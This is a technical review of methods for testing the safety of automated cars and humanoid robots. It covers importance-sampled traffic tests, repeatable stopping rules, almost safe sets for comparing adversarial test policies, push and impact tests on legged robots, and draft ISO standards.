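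With weighting, if new recordings change the estimated natural probabilities, the tester can recalculate the weights of old runs instead of repeating them, provided the old test included the affected actions often enough. The tester can use the same calculation to check how much the crash rate depends on one uncertain probability.

The need for known probabilities also limits where the method can be used. Shuo Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's engineering news service, that dense reinforcement learning could help validate medical robots and aerospace systems as well as cars. Each would need its own natural distribution P(x). The Michigan team had enough driving recordings to build one, and later made this kind of test half of a two-part assessment. There are not yet enough recordings of humanoids in crowds to build a distribution for them.

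### When the surrogate drives too carefully

Even when natural traffic is modelled accurately, the estimate can be wrong if the surrogate is a poor match for the tested car. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this failure in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by building a NADE test around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested car. The tested car is passing two slower cars, and the nearer one may start to overtake too. The test's estimate did not converge to the crash rate in natural traffic, because the test rarely explored situations where the surrogate was safe but the tested car was not.

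Yang and colleagues address this by combining a normal, an aggressive and a conservative surrogate, so that a situation counts as critical if any of the three could crash in it. With the three weighted equally, the estimates for three different simulated cars all agreed with those from natural traffic. The test still needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs, even though part of the effort went into surrogates that didn't resemble the car.

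The next step is to adapt the shares to the car being tested. The software compares the car's behaviour in critical situations with that of the current mixture, concentrates on the situations where the two differ most, and adjusts the shares to fit. When the tested car was identical to the normal surrogate, the software gave that surrogate a share of 95%, close to the correct 100%. For a car trained by reinforcement learning, it assigned shares of 65% normal, 2% aggressive and 33% conservative.

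| Tested car | Runs in natural traffic | Runs with equal shares | Runs with adapted shares | Reduction from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving formula | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million | 38% |
| Same formula, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million | 36% |

Finding the shares took 35,000 to 49,000 runs but saved hundreds of thousands or millions. The larger gain, in reliability, comes from using several surrogates. Adapting the shares can't reveal a danger that is missing from all three surrogates. Yang and colleagues' proof that the learning converges assumes that the surrogates together cover every critical state of the tested car, and a tester who treats the car as a black box can't check that assumption.

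### Why repeated tests disagree

Two laboratories that test the same car should get nearly the same crash rate. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) ran the published NADE code 100 times on one simulated car and got 100 different estimates. Small differences are normal in any random test, but the number of test runs also varied widely between repetitions. The maximum was nearly 90,000 test runs for this car and about 4,000 for two less safe ones. An organisation that certifies cars could not have set a testing budget in advance.

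In their 2025 paper on repeatable measures, Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment in pairs, with a stricter precision target of 3% at 95% confidence, and the two estimates in a pair often differed clearly. The 2021 results contained an early sign of this. The second car needed 23,200 drives in the main experiment but averaged between 2,270 and 9,400 over ten repeats, depending on ε.

The usual stopping rule probably contributes to the problem. It ends the test once the confidence interval, calculated from the results so far, is narrow enough. In the earlier example with the rare hard braking, a tester who has seen 200 crashes of equal weight would calculate an error of about 12%, although the estimate is a third too low. If no heavily weighted crash occurs, the test stops early with a low estimate. If one occurs near the start, the estimate is high and the test must run much longer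 to average it out.

These differences can change which robot appears safer. Capito and colleagues tested two controllers for a simulated two-legged robot 35 times each, pushing it as it walked. The controller that generally fell more often appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of results. A single unusually low estimate for that controller, paired with each of the other's 35 results, would be enough to produce all of these reversals.

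#### Rounding the result and stopping later

Weng and colleagues change both how laboratories report a test's result and when they stop testing. The laboratories agree on fixed intervals, and each reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its estimate. If one interval runs from 160 to 164, for example, estimates of 161 and 163 are both reported as 162. This rounding adds an error of up to half an interval, so the laboratories give up some accuracy for better agreement.

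Second, the test continues until an upper limit on the error falls below a target. The limit comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, a standard result in statistics. For weighted results between 0 and B, it is

error limit = √(2V × ln(2/c) / n) + 7B × ln(2/c) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the results so far, n the number of runs and c the accepted chance of a larger error. The first term lets a test with consistent results stop sooner. The second term allows for a variance that looks small only because no heavy crash has occurred yet.

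For NADE, Weng and colleagues set the target error at 3 × 10⁻⁹, with 99% confidence, and used intervals about 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ wide. The total error should then stay below 5.14 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly 3% of the car's crash rate. Of their 100 pairs of tests, 5 disagreed, within their limit of 10%. Every estimate fell within the stated error of the crash rate from natural traffic. They report that their longest test needed about 1/80 as many runs as the average test with the original stopping rule.

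This is a clear improvement in practice, but its guarantee is weaker than it appears. Weng and colleagues state that it holds for any fixed set of intervals, but if a car's true crash rate lies exactly on a boundary, about half of all pairs of estimates will disagree, because even very precise estimates will fall on either side. Capito and colleagues' earlier version reduces this risk by placing the first boundary at random and sharing its position among the laboratories. It also calculates in advance how many runs are needed, based on how far the altered test departs from natural behaviour. In 100 repeats on each of three controllers for a balancing pendulum, it always gave identical results for the same controller, but its failure-rate intervals were about 14 percentage points wide, which is far too coarse for a car that crashes once in six million drives.

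The stopping rule depends heavily on B. Weng and colleagues chose 0.0001, about 300 times the largest value they had observed. Their printed formula has B² where the standard inequality has B. Because B is so small, the second term with B² allows the test to stop after about 40 runs, whereas the standard formula requires at least 410,000. They describe the effort as nearly comparable to a Euro NCAP braking protocol with 134 scenarios, so they appear to have used the formula with B².

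Even 0.0001 may be too low. A crash that the surrogate did not predict can have a weight of 1 or more, as the bottom row of the braking table showed, and the standard formula with B = 2 would require about eight billion runs. A tester can avoid that many runs only by assuming that the surrogate predicts nearly every kind of crash. If two laboratories use the same surrogate and it fails to predict some kind of crash, their results can agree perfectly and still both be too low.

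## Does passing a more aggressive test guarantee passing a milder one?

Passing a more aggressive test does not always guarantee passing a milder one, as Weng and colleagues show in their 2022 paper on aggressiveness. If it did, testers would not need a model of natural traffic, because a car that survived very aggressive drivers would also survive ordinary ones. The guarantee did hold in the earlier example with one follower and several leaders. At 20 m/s, the follower survived hard braking from any gap over 20 m, and all of those gaps were also large enough for gentler braking.

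### Mapping where the car is safe

Weng and colleagues compare tests by the starting states that the robot survives. They call a set Φ of starting states *almost safe* if it contains no failure states and

P(a run that starts in Φ leaves Φ) ≤ ε

The tester chooses a small probability ε, such as 0.01, and draws the starting states at random from the set. Each almost safe set is specific to one tested robot and one testing policy.

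The condition covers any exit from the set, so it is stricter than one that covers only crashes. A ten-second run can end just before a collision, for instance with the car doing 20 m/s and a stationary vehicle 3 m ahead. The set cannot include that final state, so the run counts as an exit. If ε were zero, every run would end in a state from which the next run is also safe, and the robot would avoid collisions for as long as the background agents kept to the same policy.

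To find the set, the software starts with the whole operational domain, divided into cells. When a run fails, the software removes the cells that led to the failure. When a run reaches a new state that no failure has ruled out, the software adds that state. The search stops once a long enough series of runs has stayed inside the set without changing it.

### Why 917 runs are enough

The required length of that series follows from a short calculation. Suppose the set is not almost safe, so that a run leaves it with a probability greater than ε. One run then stays inside with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent runs all stay inside with a probability below

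(1 − ε)^N

The tester wants this probability of being fooled to be no more than some small number β. Taking logarithms of (1 − ε)^N ≤ β gives N × ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln β. Because ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, this is −9.2103 / −0.01005 = 916.4, so the tester needs 917 runs to conclude with 99.99% confidence that at most 1% of runs leave the set. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of set and the same bound for walking robots.

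The bound needs no model of the robot, but it takes many more runs to establish that failures are rare. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the number of runs to 9,206. To show that a car fails no more than once in six million runs, the tester would need about 55 million runs without a failure. The 1% can also be unevenly spread, since a car may fail every time in one small part of the set and never elsewhere.

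The confidence level applies to a single candidate set, but the search may try many. Each faulty candidate has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, so if the search tries 50 of them, the chance of accepting one could be as high as 1 in 200.

### A stricter meaning of "more aggressive"

Testers often call a policy more aggressive because it causes more failures or takes more extreme actions. Weng and colleagues use a stricter definition. If Φ₁ is the robot's almost safe set against policy 1 and Φ₂ its set against policy 2, then policy 1 is more aggressive only if

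Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂

with Φ₂ containing at least one state that Φ₁ does not. Any starting state that is safe against policy 1 then lies in Φ₂ as well, so a pass carries over, apart from the small probability ε. The braking leaders meet this definition at 20 m/s, because the gaps over 20 m are a subset of the gaps over 6 m, which are a subset of the gaps over 1.5 m.

Failure counts can't establish that passing one test guarantees passing another. Suppose a tester tries 100 starting states. The car fails from 40 of them against policy A and from only 15 against policy B, but 5 of those 15 are states from which it passed against A. Passing against A therefore doesn't guarantee passing against B, even though A causes more failures. Under the set-based definition, neither policy is more aggressive than the other.

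Passing a test with extreme actions doesn't guarantee passing a milder one either. In the same paper, one simulated walking robot stayed up after a 20-newton sideways push but fell after a 10-newton one.

Under this definition, the ranking also depends on the robots in the comparison, so policy 1 may be more aggressive against one car but not against another. Weng and colleagues offer a way to check the ranking that takes much less work than mapping both sets. The tester finds Φ₁, then starts 917 runs inside it with policy 2 in control. If every run stays inside, or strays only into a negligible area, policy 1 is at least as aggressive. A single collision disproves the claim. The tester therefore still has to run the milder policy before relying on a pass against the aggressive one.

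### Two cars against five lead drivers

The driving experiment used a simulated straight road with three lanes. Four numbers described the scene: the gap to a lead car (up to 50 m), that car's sideways offset (up to one lane either way) and the speed of each car (up to 25 m/s). Only a rear-end collision counted as a failure.

Weng and colleagues tested two controllers. One keeps to its lane and avoids collisions only by braking, using the Intelligent Driver Model. The other can also change lanes, according to the MOBIL rule. Five policies took turns driving the lead car:

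- *Steady* keeps its lane and speed.
- *Braking* keeps its lane and brakes to a stop, as in standard tests of automatic braking.
- *Cut-in* behaves like the braking policy if it starts in the tested car's lane. Otherwise it drives in the next lane until the tested car is closing in and less than two seconds from contact, then moves across and brakes to a stop.
- *Predictive* forecasts where the tested car will go and steers towards that path, changing lanes several times if necessary.
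- *Learned* is a small neural network, trained with rewards for rear-end collisions and short distances, that picks a speed and a lane ten times a second.

The last three never move across when the gap is 2 m or less. Each policy drove 1,000 runs against each controller, from starting states spread evenly over the domain.

| Lead-car policy | Lane-changing car fails | Lane-keeping car fails |
|---|---|---|
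| Steady | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Braking | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cut-in | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Predictive | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Learned | 40.7% | 41.0% |

The policies rank in the same order by failure rate for both controllers, and by this measure the learned policy is the most aggressive. These rates are not estimates of how often crashes would happen on the road. Even the steady policy causes collisions, because some starting states make them unavoidable, such as a fast car right behind a stationary one.

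The almost safe sets do not support that ranking. The next table gives the share of the domain where only one of two policies makes the tested car unsafe.

| Policies compared | Lane-changing car | Lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in and predictive | Only cut-in 6.0%, only predictive 11.6% | Only cut-in 4.0%, only predictive 7.2% |
| Cut-in and learned | Only cut-in 7.0%, only learned 31.5% | Only cut-in 6.0%, only learned 29.2% |
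| Predictive and learned | Only predictive 5.8%, only learned 24.5% | Only predictive 5.3%, only learned 25.2% |

The lane-changing car's safe set against the learned policy covers about 59% of the domain. That set includes the 7% of the domain that is unsafe only against the cut-in policy, so about 12% of the starting states that appear safe against the learned policy are unsafe against the cut-in policy. Testing with the learned policy misses about two-fifths of the states that are unsafe against the cut-in policy.

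Some policies do rank clearly. For both controllers, cut-in is more aggressive than braking, which is more aggressive than steady driving. The learned policy is more aggressive than braking against the lane-changing car, but against the lane-keeping car it misses states covering 0.2% of the domain. A difference that small may come from the limited accuracy of the sets, since each tested point in the maps represents gaps within 5 m and speeds within 5 m/s of its own. The differences of 4 to 7% are harder to dismiss, particularly because they appear with both controllers.

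Weng and colleagues also tried their quicker check on all 20 ordered pairs of policies, with the tested car using either controller at random. Ten pairs passed after 917 runs each. Four needed a full search for the second set, which took 2,398 runs on average. A collision settled the other six early.

Weng and colleagues did not fit any of the five policies to records of human driving, so their experiment compares scripts and attackers with one another rather than emulation with aggression. It does show that the policy with the highest failure rate can miss dangers that a simple script exposes.

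### Attacking too early

One pair of runs shows how the learned policy fails to cause a collision that the cut-in policy causes. The lead car starts in the next lane, 10 m ahead and travelling at 20 m/s, while the lane-changing car travels at only 5 m/s. The learned policy almost immediately moves across and brakes abruptly, and the tested car stops behind it without a collision. The cut-in policy stays in its own lane for much longer, then moves across and brakes when the tested car can no longer avoid a collision.

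A car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 2 m from 5 m/s but needs 19 m from 15 m/s. An immediate attack therefore happens when the tested car is safest. The cut-in policy waits, which gives the car time to speed up and close in. The car is safe against the learned policy in its starting state, but the cut-in policy leads it into a state where it is no longer safe.

Passing a test against an attacker that always takes the worst possible action guarantees passing against every milder policy. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* that testing this action at every state in the set is enough. The worst action is the one that pushes the scene closest to the edge of the set, or furthest beyond it. If this action leaves the scene inside the set, any other action does too, and the same argument applies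 at the next step.

For a well-behaved follower, the leader's worst action is to brake as hard as possible, which is why passes carried over in the car-following example. In the lane-change case, the worst action at the start was to wait. A tester can identify the worst action only by knowing how the tested car will respond, and the tester doesn't know this when the car is a black box. Training an attacker with rewards, as in the earlier section on dangerous policies, produces a good guess at the worst action but no proof that the guess is right.

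### No best order for every possible robot

The five policies differ in which actions they take. Tests can also cover the same states and actions in a different order. A tester looking for failures might try the hardest braking first, for example, and expect to need fewer runs. Weng and colleagues prove that no order is better than any other on average over all possible robots. For any two search methods T₁ and T₂ that draw on the same tests, and for any sequence of m results,

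sum over all robots f of P(results | f, m, T₁) = sum over all robots f of P(results | f, m, T₂)

The theorem adapts the "no free lunch" theorem from optimisation. A small example with two tests and four possible robots shows how it works.

| Robot | Leader brakes hard | Leader brakes gently |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass |
| B | Fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail |
| D | Fail | Fail |

Robots B and D fail under hard braking, and C and D fail under gentle braking, so a tester who starts with either test finds a failure immediately in two of the four robots. Adapting the search to earlier results doesn't help, because a robot that passes under hard braking is equally likely to be A, which also passes under gentle braking, or C, which fails.

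This conclusion depends on treating the four robots as equally likely. Robot C copes with hard braking but crashes under gentle braking, which is possible but odd. If a tester rules it out, starting with hard braking finds a failure on the first test in two of the three remaining robots, while starting with gentle braking does so in only one. Even this little knowledge of how robots behave makes it better to test hard braking first.

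Weng and colleagues define a black box as a robot for which every possible behaviour is equally likely. This is a much stronger assumption than the usual meaning, that the tester can't see inside. If there were 1,000 pass-or-fail tests and every pattern of results were equally likely, nearly all robots would fail between 45 and 55% of them, and any search would find its first failure after about two tests. Real cars fail so rarely that testers have to search for failures, so the assumption clearly doesn't describe them.

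Weng and colleagues concede that the theorem does not hold over the whole domain of their own experiment with cars, because an engine cannot deliver every acceleration at every moment, a car can't move freely sideways, and a car that has braked to a stop normally stays there. They add that the theorem might still apply within some part of a domain, and that its assumptions come closer to being true as robots and their surroundings become more complex.

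Other results also suggest that different driving systems share weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues trained their attacker CARS against one research planner, then used it unchanged against two others. The UN reference driver could have avoided 87.8% and 86.0% of the resulting collisions, close to the 89% for the original planner. The attacks therefore stayed fair, but these figures don't show whether they found collisions as quickly. In the camera tests by Xu and colleagues, scenes that made one driving system fail often made the others fail too.

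The overlap is greatest between similar systems. *AdvDiffuser* (2024) tested learned attackers against planners they had not trained on. The attackers did best against planners built like their original target, and a rule-based planner had the lowest collision rate against all of them. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about new kinds of system. For example, dangerous scenes taken from human crash reports may be a poor guide to what is dangerous for a car that never gets distracted but sometimes misreads a shadow.

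### When the tested car is inconsistent

Robot C may be less unusual than it seems. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call an autopilot *rational* if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones, and they argue that most test methods are based on this assumption. They tested eight openly available autopilots, and most were not rational. All four AI-based autopilots failed some milder cases after passing harder ones, at rates of 1.7 to 7.3% in one or two types of scenario.

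Li and colleagues trace the problem to how autopilots choose between manoeuvres. Suppose a car needs 5 seconds to pull out of a side road and get clear, but its software pulls out whenever it predicts that the next car is more than 4 seconds away. That car approaches at a steady 15 m/s.

| Distance of the other car | Time until it arrives | What the tested car does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.7 s | Waits | Pass |
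| 65 m | 4.3 s | Pulls out | Collision |
| 90 m | 6.0 s | Pulls out | Pass |

The car passes the 40 m case by waiting, even though that case leaves the least time and looks like the most severe test. A tester who tried only 40 m would miss the collision at 65 m. An almost safe set can represent this pattern because its definition does not require the safe distances to form one unbroken range.

Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational, so that testers can concentrate on the hardest cases that a car should be able to handle. They also ask for determinacy, which means that a car that completes a manoeuvre should also complete it when started from any point along the way. Without determinacy, one successful run gives little evidence that the car would succeed if started from the states it passed through. They conclude that current autopilots do not allow strong enough guarantees.

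### The driver who changes their mind

Drivers in realistic traffic are often erratic without being aggressive. They slow down for no clear reason, start a lane change and abandon it, or sit at a green light. Rewarding a simulated attacker for getting close does little to encourage these behaviours.

Suppose engineers correct the software in the example so that the car pulls out only if it has more than 5 seconds before an approaching car arrives. An attacker that approaches at 15 m/s from 40 m away causes no collision, because the tested car waits. A hesitant driver at the same distance slows to 6 m/s, perhaps while looking for a house number. At that speed they are 6.7 seconds away, so the tested car pulls out. The driver then accelerates at 2 m/s² without looking and reaches the junction after 4 seconds, while the tested car is still in the way.

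A search could find this trick, but a reward for closing the distance, like the one Hao and colleagues used, discourages the slowing down it depends on. A naturalistic policy would reproduce the hesitation if it appeared in the recordings.

A smaller ε also makes a naturalistic policy more demanding. In the earlier illustration, real leaders braked too hard for the follower once in 10,000 braking events. A follower in that position easily counts as almost safe in natural traffic if ε is 0.01, but not if ε is one in a million, though showing that it fails the stricter standard reliably takes a great many runs. As ε shrinks, the naturalistic set loses every starting state from which any recorded behaviour could cause a crash, including odd behaviour that the attacker never tries.

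Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* that two policies lead to the same safe set in the limit if, at every state, both can take the same *critical actions*, meaning those that could carry the scene out of the set. The frequency of those actions affects only how many runs the search needs. An attacker that takes every action people take at least occasionally could therefore replace natural traffic and find the set faster. An attacker that always takes the action it estimates to be worst may not be a valid replacement, because it leaves out other critical actions.

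In practice, aggressive and ordinary tests expose many of the same weaknesses. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compared driving policies trained in different ways. Training only on replayed scenes gave average crash rates of 18.65% in normal traffic and 40.31% in adversarial traffic. Training on selected attacks that the car could survive lowered both averages, to 11.80% and 31.37%.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compared two related planners and found that the one that drove better in normal conditions lost more of its performance when another car attacked it. It also reacted later and braked less firmly. Averages like these can't show whether a planner that passes the more aggressive test from a particular starting state would also pass the milder one from that state. The almost safe sets are meant to show that.

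### The cost of adding more cars

The experiment had one lead car and four numbers to describe the scene. Every further car adds at least three, for its distance, sideways offset and speed. The 2021 paper on guaranteed safety assurance gives the number of cells needed to cover a set as

N ≥ |Φ| / (2δ)^n

where |Φ| is the size of the set, δ is how far each cell extends from its centre, and n is the number of values that describe the scene. With ten cells for each value, one other car requires 10⁴ cells, two require 10⁷ and five require 10¹⁶. Even at a million runs per second, visiting each cell once in the last case would take over 300 years.

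Both 2021 papers reduce the work by testing only states near the boundary of the set, since a scene that changes a little at each step has to pass through them to leave the set. This helps less as the number of values grows. With ten cells in each direction, a boundary layer one cell thick contains 59% of all cells when there are four values and 97% when there are sixteen.

Checking an already proposed set still takes only 917 runs, however many cars are in the scene. But as cars are added, the permitted 1% covers far more situations, from about 100 cells with one other car to 100,000 with two. Weng and colleagues suggest accepting coarser cells or starting from a set that experts already expect to be safe, and they leave a better solution to future work. The group's later papers on repeatable testing (Capito et al., 2024; Weng et al., 2025) estimate failure rates and other averages instead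 of mapping safe sets, so they do not solve this problem.

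## How are humanoid robots tested against pushes and crowds?

In a small group of studies, testers push legged robots, most of them simulated, and count the falls. One of these studies included the walking robot that withstood a 20-newton push but fell at 10 newtons. The testers chose the pushes themselves instead of taking them from records of real crowds, so these studies are closer to aggressive tests than to naturalistic ones.

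### Why stopping may not be safe

A car in trouble can usually brake, and it stays upright when stationary. A walking robot must keep adjusting its legs to stay balanced, so it can fall without touching anyone, and stopping suddenly can make it fall. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts the power, a common safeguard on factory machines, could make such a robot collapse.

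In their 2022 study of legged robots, Weng and colleagues tested sudden changes of speed in simulation, without pushing the robots. One two-legged robot could speed up to 1.5 m/s safely but fell easily when told to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. Another, Cassie, was told to switch back and forth between its lowest and highest speeds. It followed slow switching safely and barely responded to very fast switching, but it fell at frequencies in between. US regulators test the stability of cars in a similar way, by swinging the steering from side to side. The real humanoid robot Digit, running its supplied software, once had the same weakness and could fall when someone moved the speed joystick back and forth. In a crowd, a navigation program that keeps switching between going and yielding could produce similar commands.

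A fall also endangers people whom the robot would otherwise have missed. As a rough estimate, a rigid robot 1.7 m tall that topples from a lean of five degrees, pivoting at its feet, reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). It can hit anyone within 1.7 m on the side where it falls, so a one-metre gap that is comfortable for a wheeled robot may be too small for a humanoid.

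### Pushing Cassie from all sides

In the 2022 paper on aggressiveness, Weng and colleagues pushed the torso of a simulated Cassie robot as it tried to walk forwards at 0.4 m/s. They alternated one second of pushing with one second without force, for up to ten seconds. Each push combined up to 40 N forwards or backwards with up to 20 N to either side. Each run began at a speed between −0.2 m/s (walking backwards) and 0.8 m/s, with the robot slowing down, walking steadily or speeding up. Only a fall counted as a failure. The test was open-loop because the tester fixed the force before each run.

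The robot Cassie used one of two controllers, the programs that move its joints. The first was a neural network with a memory of past steps, trained by reinforcement learning. It was weakest against pushes from the rear left, especially at low speed or when walking backwards. The second, tuned by an evolutionary search, was weaker against pushes from the front. Starting with pushes from behind would find failures faster in the first controller than in the second, so the best order of tests depended on the controller.

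The robot fell from the 10-newton push while the neural network was controlling it. It was moving at 0.2 m/s and slowing down, and the push was purely sideways. Weng and colleagues suggest that a controller may react less stiffly to a small force than to a large one. They found such cases rare.

A further test compared two smaller sets of forces, each concentrated on different directions and strengths. One of Cassie's controllers was chosen at random for each run. Over 1,000 runs per set, Cassie fell in 17% of runs with the first set and 10% with the second. The first set was also at least as aggressive under the stricter definition based on almost safe sets, so failure rates and safe sets gave the same ranking, unlike in the experiment with lead cars.

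The study of legged robots found that the direction of a push can matter as much as its strength. With a third controller, Cassie stayed upright through 100 runs of a 40 N push along its path combined with 25 N from the left. When the 25 N came from the right instead, it fell in 5 of 10 runs. To look for a cause, Weng and colleagues let the robot walk undisturbed. At 0.2 m/s it drifted slightly to its left and was more stable against pushes from the left, while at 0.4 m/s it drifted right and was more stable against pushes from the right. The drift was less than 5 cm in ten seconds, so an observer might not notice it.

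### A biped that can only fall forwards or backwards

Capito and colleagues used a simpler simulated robot, Rabbit, to estimate a failure rate. Rabbit has five links and moves only in a vertical plane, so it cannot fall sideways. At a speed between −1 and 1 m/s, it met a force that kept reversing direction:

F(t) = M × sgn(sin(2πft))

Here sgn gives +1 or −1, M is the strength of the push (−20 to 80 N), and f is its frequency (0.1 to 10 Hz). Each push lasts five seconds at the lowest frequency and a twentieth of a second at the highest.

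Estimating a robot's failure rate requires knowing how likely each push is in ordinary use. Capito and colleagues found no test standard for legged robots that gave these probabilities, so they assumed a bell curve over speed, strength and frequency. They drew tests evenly from the whole range and weighted the results by the assumed probabilities, as in the importance sampling used for cars. A controller trained by reinforcement learning had a higher fall rate than one based on a physical model. This ranking holds for the assumed bell curve and could change under the pushes of a real crowd.

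Efficient importance sampling is also harder to design for walking robots than for cars. With cars, a simple surrogate can usually predict that harder braking by the vehicle ahead is more dangerous, so the test can concentrate on hard braking. Capito and colleagues point out that a stronger push does not necessarily make a legged robot more likely to fall, and they left the design of a more efficient test distribution to later work.

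### Hitting a real humanoid

For decades, researchers tested real legged robots by shoving them, kicking them or hitting them with hockey sticks, and nobody could repeat such a blow exactly. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) adopted a machine from car-safety and helmet research. It uses compressed air to drive a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line, at a speed the operator can set to within 0.1 m/s.

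The ram struck Digit from the front, 99 cm above the floor, while the robot walked in place. Foam protected the contact point, and a loose tether to an overhead rail kept the robot from hitting the floor. For each of three controllers, the team gradually raised the air pressure and stopped after two falls in a row, which gave 36 hits in all. The best overall controller withstood a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about that of an Olympic boxer's average straight punch (26.5 kg·m/s). The comparison is approximate because the foam and the impact surface differ from a boxing glove.

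Some harder hits did less harm than weaker ones. With an older version of the manufacturer's own controller, Digit fell when hit at 3.89 m/s but recovered when hit at 4.23 m/s. With another controller, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. These are single hits, and the robot was at a different point in its step each time. The risk of falling could still rise steadily with speed, with the outcome of each hit also depending on which foot happened to be on the ground. The simulated Cassie results are better evidence that the risk itself can be irregular, because they come from many runs.

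#### Momentum or force?

Weng and colleagues argue that testers should specify a blow by its momentum instead of its force. The average force depends on how long the contact lasts:

average force = change in momentum / contact time

A 6.4 kg ram moving at 4 m/s has a momentum of 25.6 kg·m/s. To take two illustrative times, the average force is 1,280 N if the ram stops in 0.02 s and 512 N if it stops in 0.05 s. In the experiment, the ram slowed more quickly against some controllers than others. A test that prescribed a fixed force would therefore subject different robots to different impacts.

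For slower contacts, such as a person leaning on a robot, a tester would have to specify how long the push lasts as well as the momentum it delivers. A 40 N push that lasts one second, as in the Cassie test, delivers 40 kg·m/s, 50% more than the boxer's punch, but the robot has time to take a step during the push.

A robot may survive a push once and fall when the same push is repeated, so a single success is a poor measure of its safety margin. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead report the momentum that a humanoid survives in 80% of attempts. Their learned controller raised this threshold by 16.7% over the best alternative they tried and nearly halved the recovery time. Such a threshold makes robots easy to compare, but it can miss a weakness at a particular lower strength. It is also a poor guide to the safety margin in daily use, where a robot that fell after one shove in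 five would be far too dangerous. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses an adversary to train humanoid motion skills, but a robot trained this way may still be weak against kinds of push that the adversary never tried.

### How well does a humanoid follow commands?

Staying upright is not enough in a crowd. A robot also has to move as its navigation program intends, because a planned gap of half a metre is of little use if the legs carry the robot somewhere else. In their 2025 paper on repeatable measures, Weng and colleagues tested this with a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, without pushing it. The robot stepped in place for at least three seconds and then received a random command of up to 0.3 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, combined with a turn. The error score used the last three seconds of each test, or 150 time steps:

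score = 1 − exp(−6 × the sum of squared errors over the 150 steps)

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. By this formula, a steady error of 0.03 m/s scores about 0.56.

In simulation, 40 assessments with different sampling methods all gave a score of 0.47. With the real robot, two assessments a week apart, of 240 and 222 tests, both gave 0.39. Lower scores are better, so the robot appeared to follow commands slightly better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Weng and colleagues call this a clear discrepancy, but the true scores could be the same, because each score is guaranteed only to within 0.078 and the two ranges overlap by about half.

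The score depends on which commands the robot receives. Weng and colleagues wanted to base the commands on the robot's real working conditions, as tests of cars use recorded driving, but they had too little data and left a more realistic distribution of commands to future work. A crowd test would also need faster commands, since people walk at around 1.3 m/s, more than four times the highest forward speed in this test.

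### Humanoids near people

Push tests do not cover the danger that a robot will hit a bystander. In June 2026, Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reported for The Asia Business Daily that a G1 had kicked a kindergarten boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang. The boy leaned in close during the robot's martial arts routine, and a spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. According to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

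Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child with a swinging arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator. In all three cases the robot's own movement caused the contact, and nobody had pushed it. A robot could pass every impactor test and still kick a child. A test for this would need simulated people who walk up to the robot while it is performing, and would have to count contact with its arms and legs as a failure even if it stays upright. (Lim puts the force of a G1 kick at about 100 N, but without the contact time this is a poor guide to the injury it could cause.)

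Controlled trials with people have avoided such dangers. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten volunteers at a university in Taiwan walked towards a mobile robot along a corridor 3.2 m wide, starting about 30 m away. The researchers recorded distances and speeds and asked how comfortable each encounter felt. They had told the volunteers to react to the robot as they would to a bicycle on a pavement, so the results are useful for studying how the two share the work of avoiding each other, but not for estimating how often pedestrians step aside without instructions.

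Trials in real crowds need safeguards that can affect the result, even with a wheeled robot. In the science museum, the robot built by Zhu and colleagues could not detect people beside or behind it, and it planned paths for a circle large enough to hold both itself and its supervisor. A humanoid would also need protection against falling. A tether like Digit's works in a laboratory, but in a public hall it would limit where the robot could go and might change how people behave around it.

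### What the standards cover

ISO's draft standard, ISO 25785-1, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shopping mall or station. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots. In June 2026 the first part was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says drafting began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project to adopt the standard in Europe.

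ISO began this work because its existing standards left a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. For robots among the public, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO's accompanying test methods specify the apparatus, procedure and pass conditions for checking stability on slopes, steps and gaps, and during braking and acceleration. The dynamic tests ISO lists cover the ground and the robot's own movements, but not pushes from passers-by.

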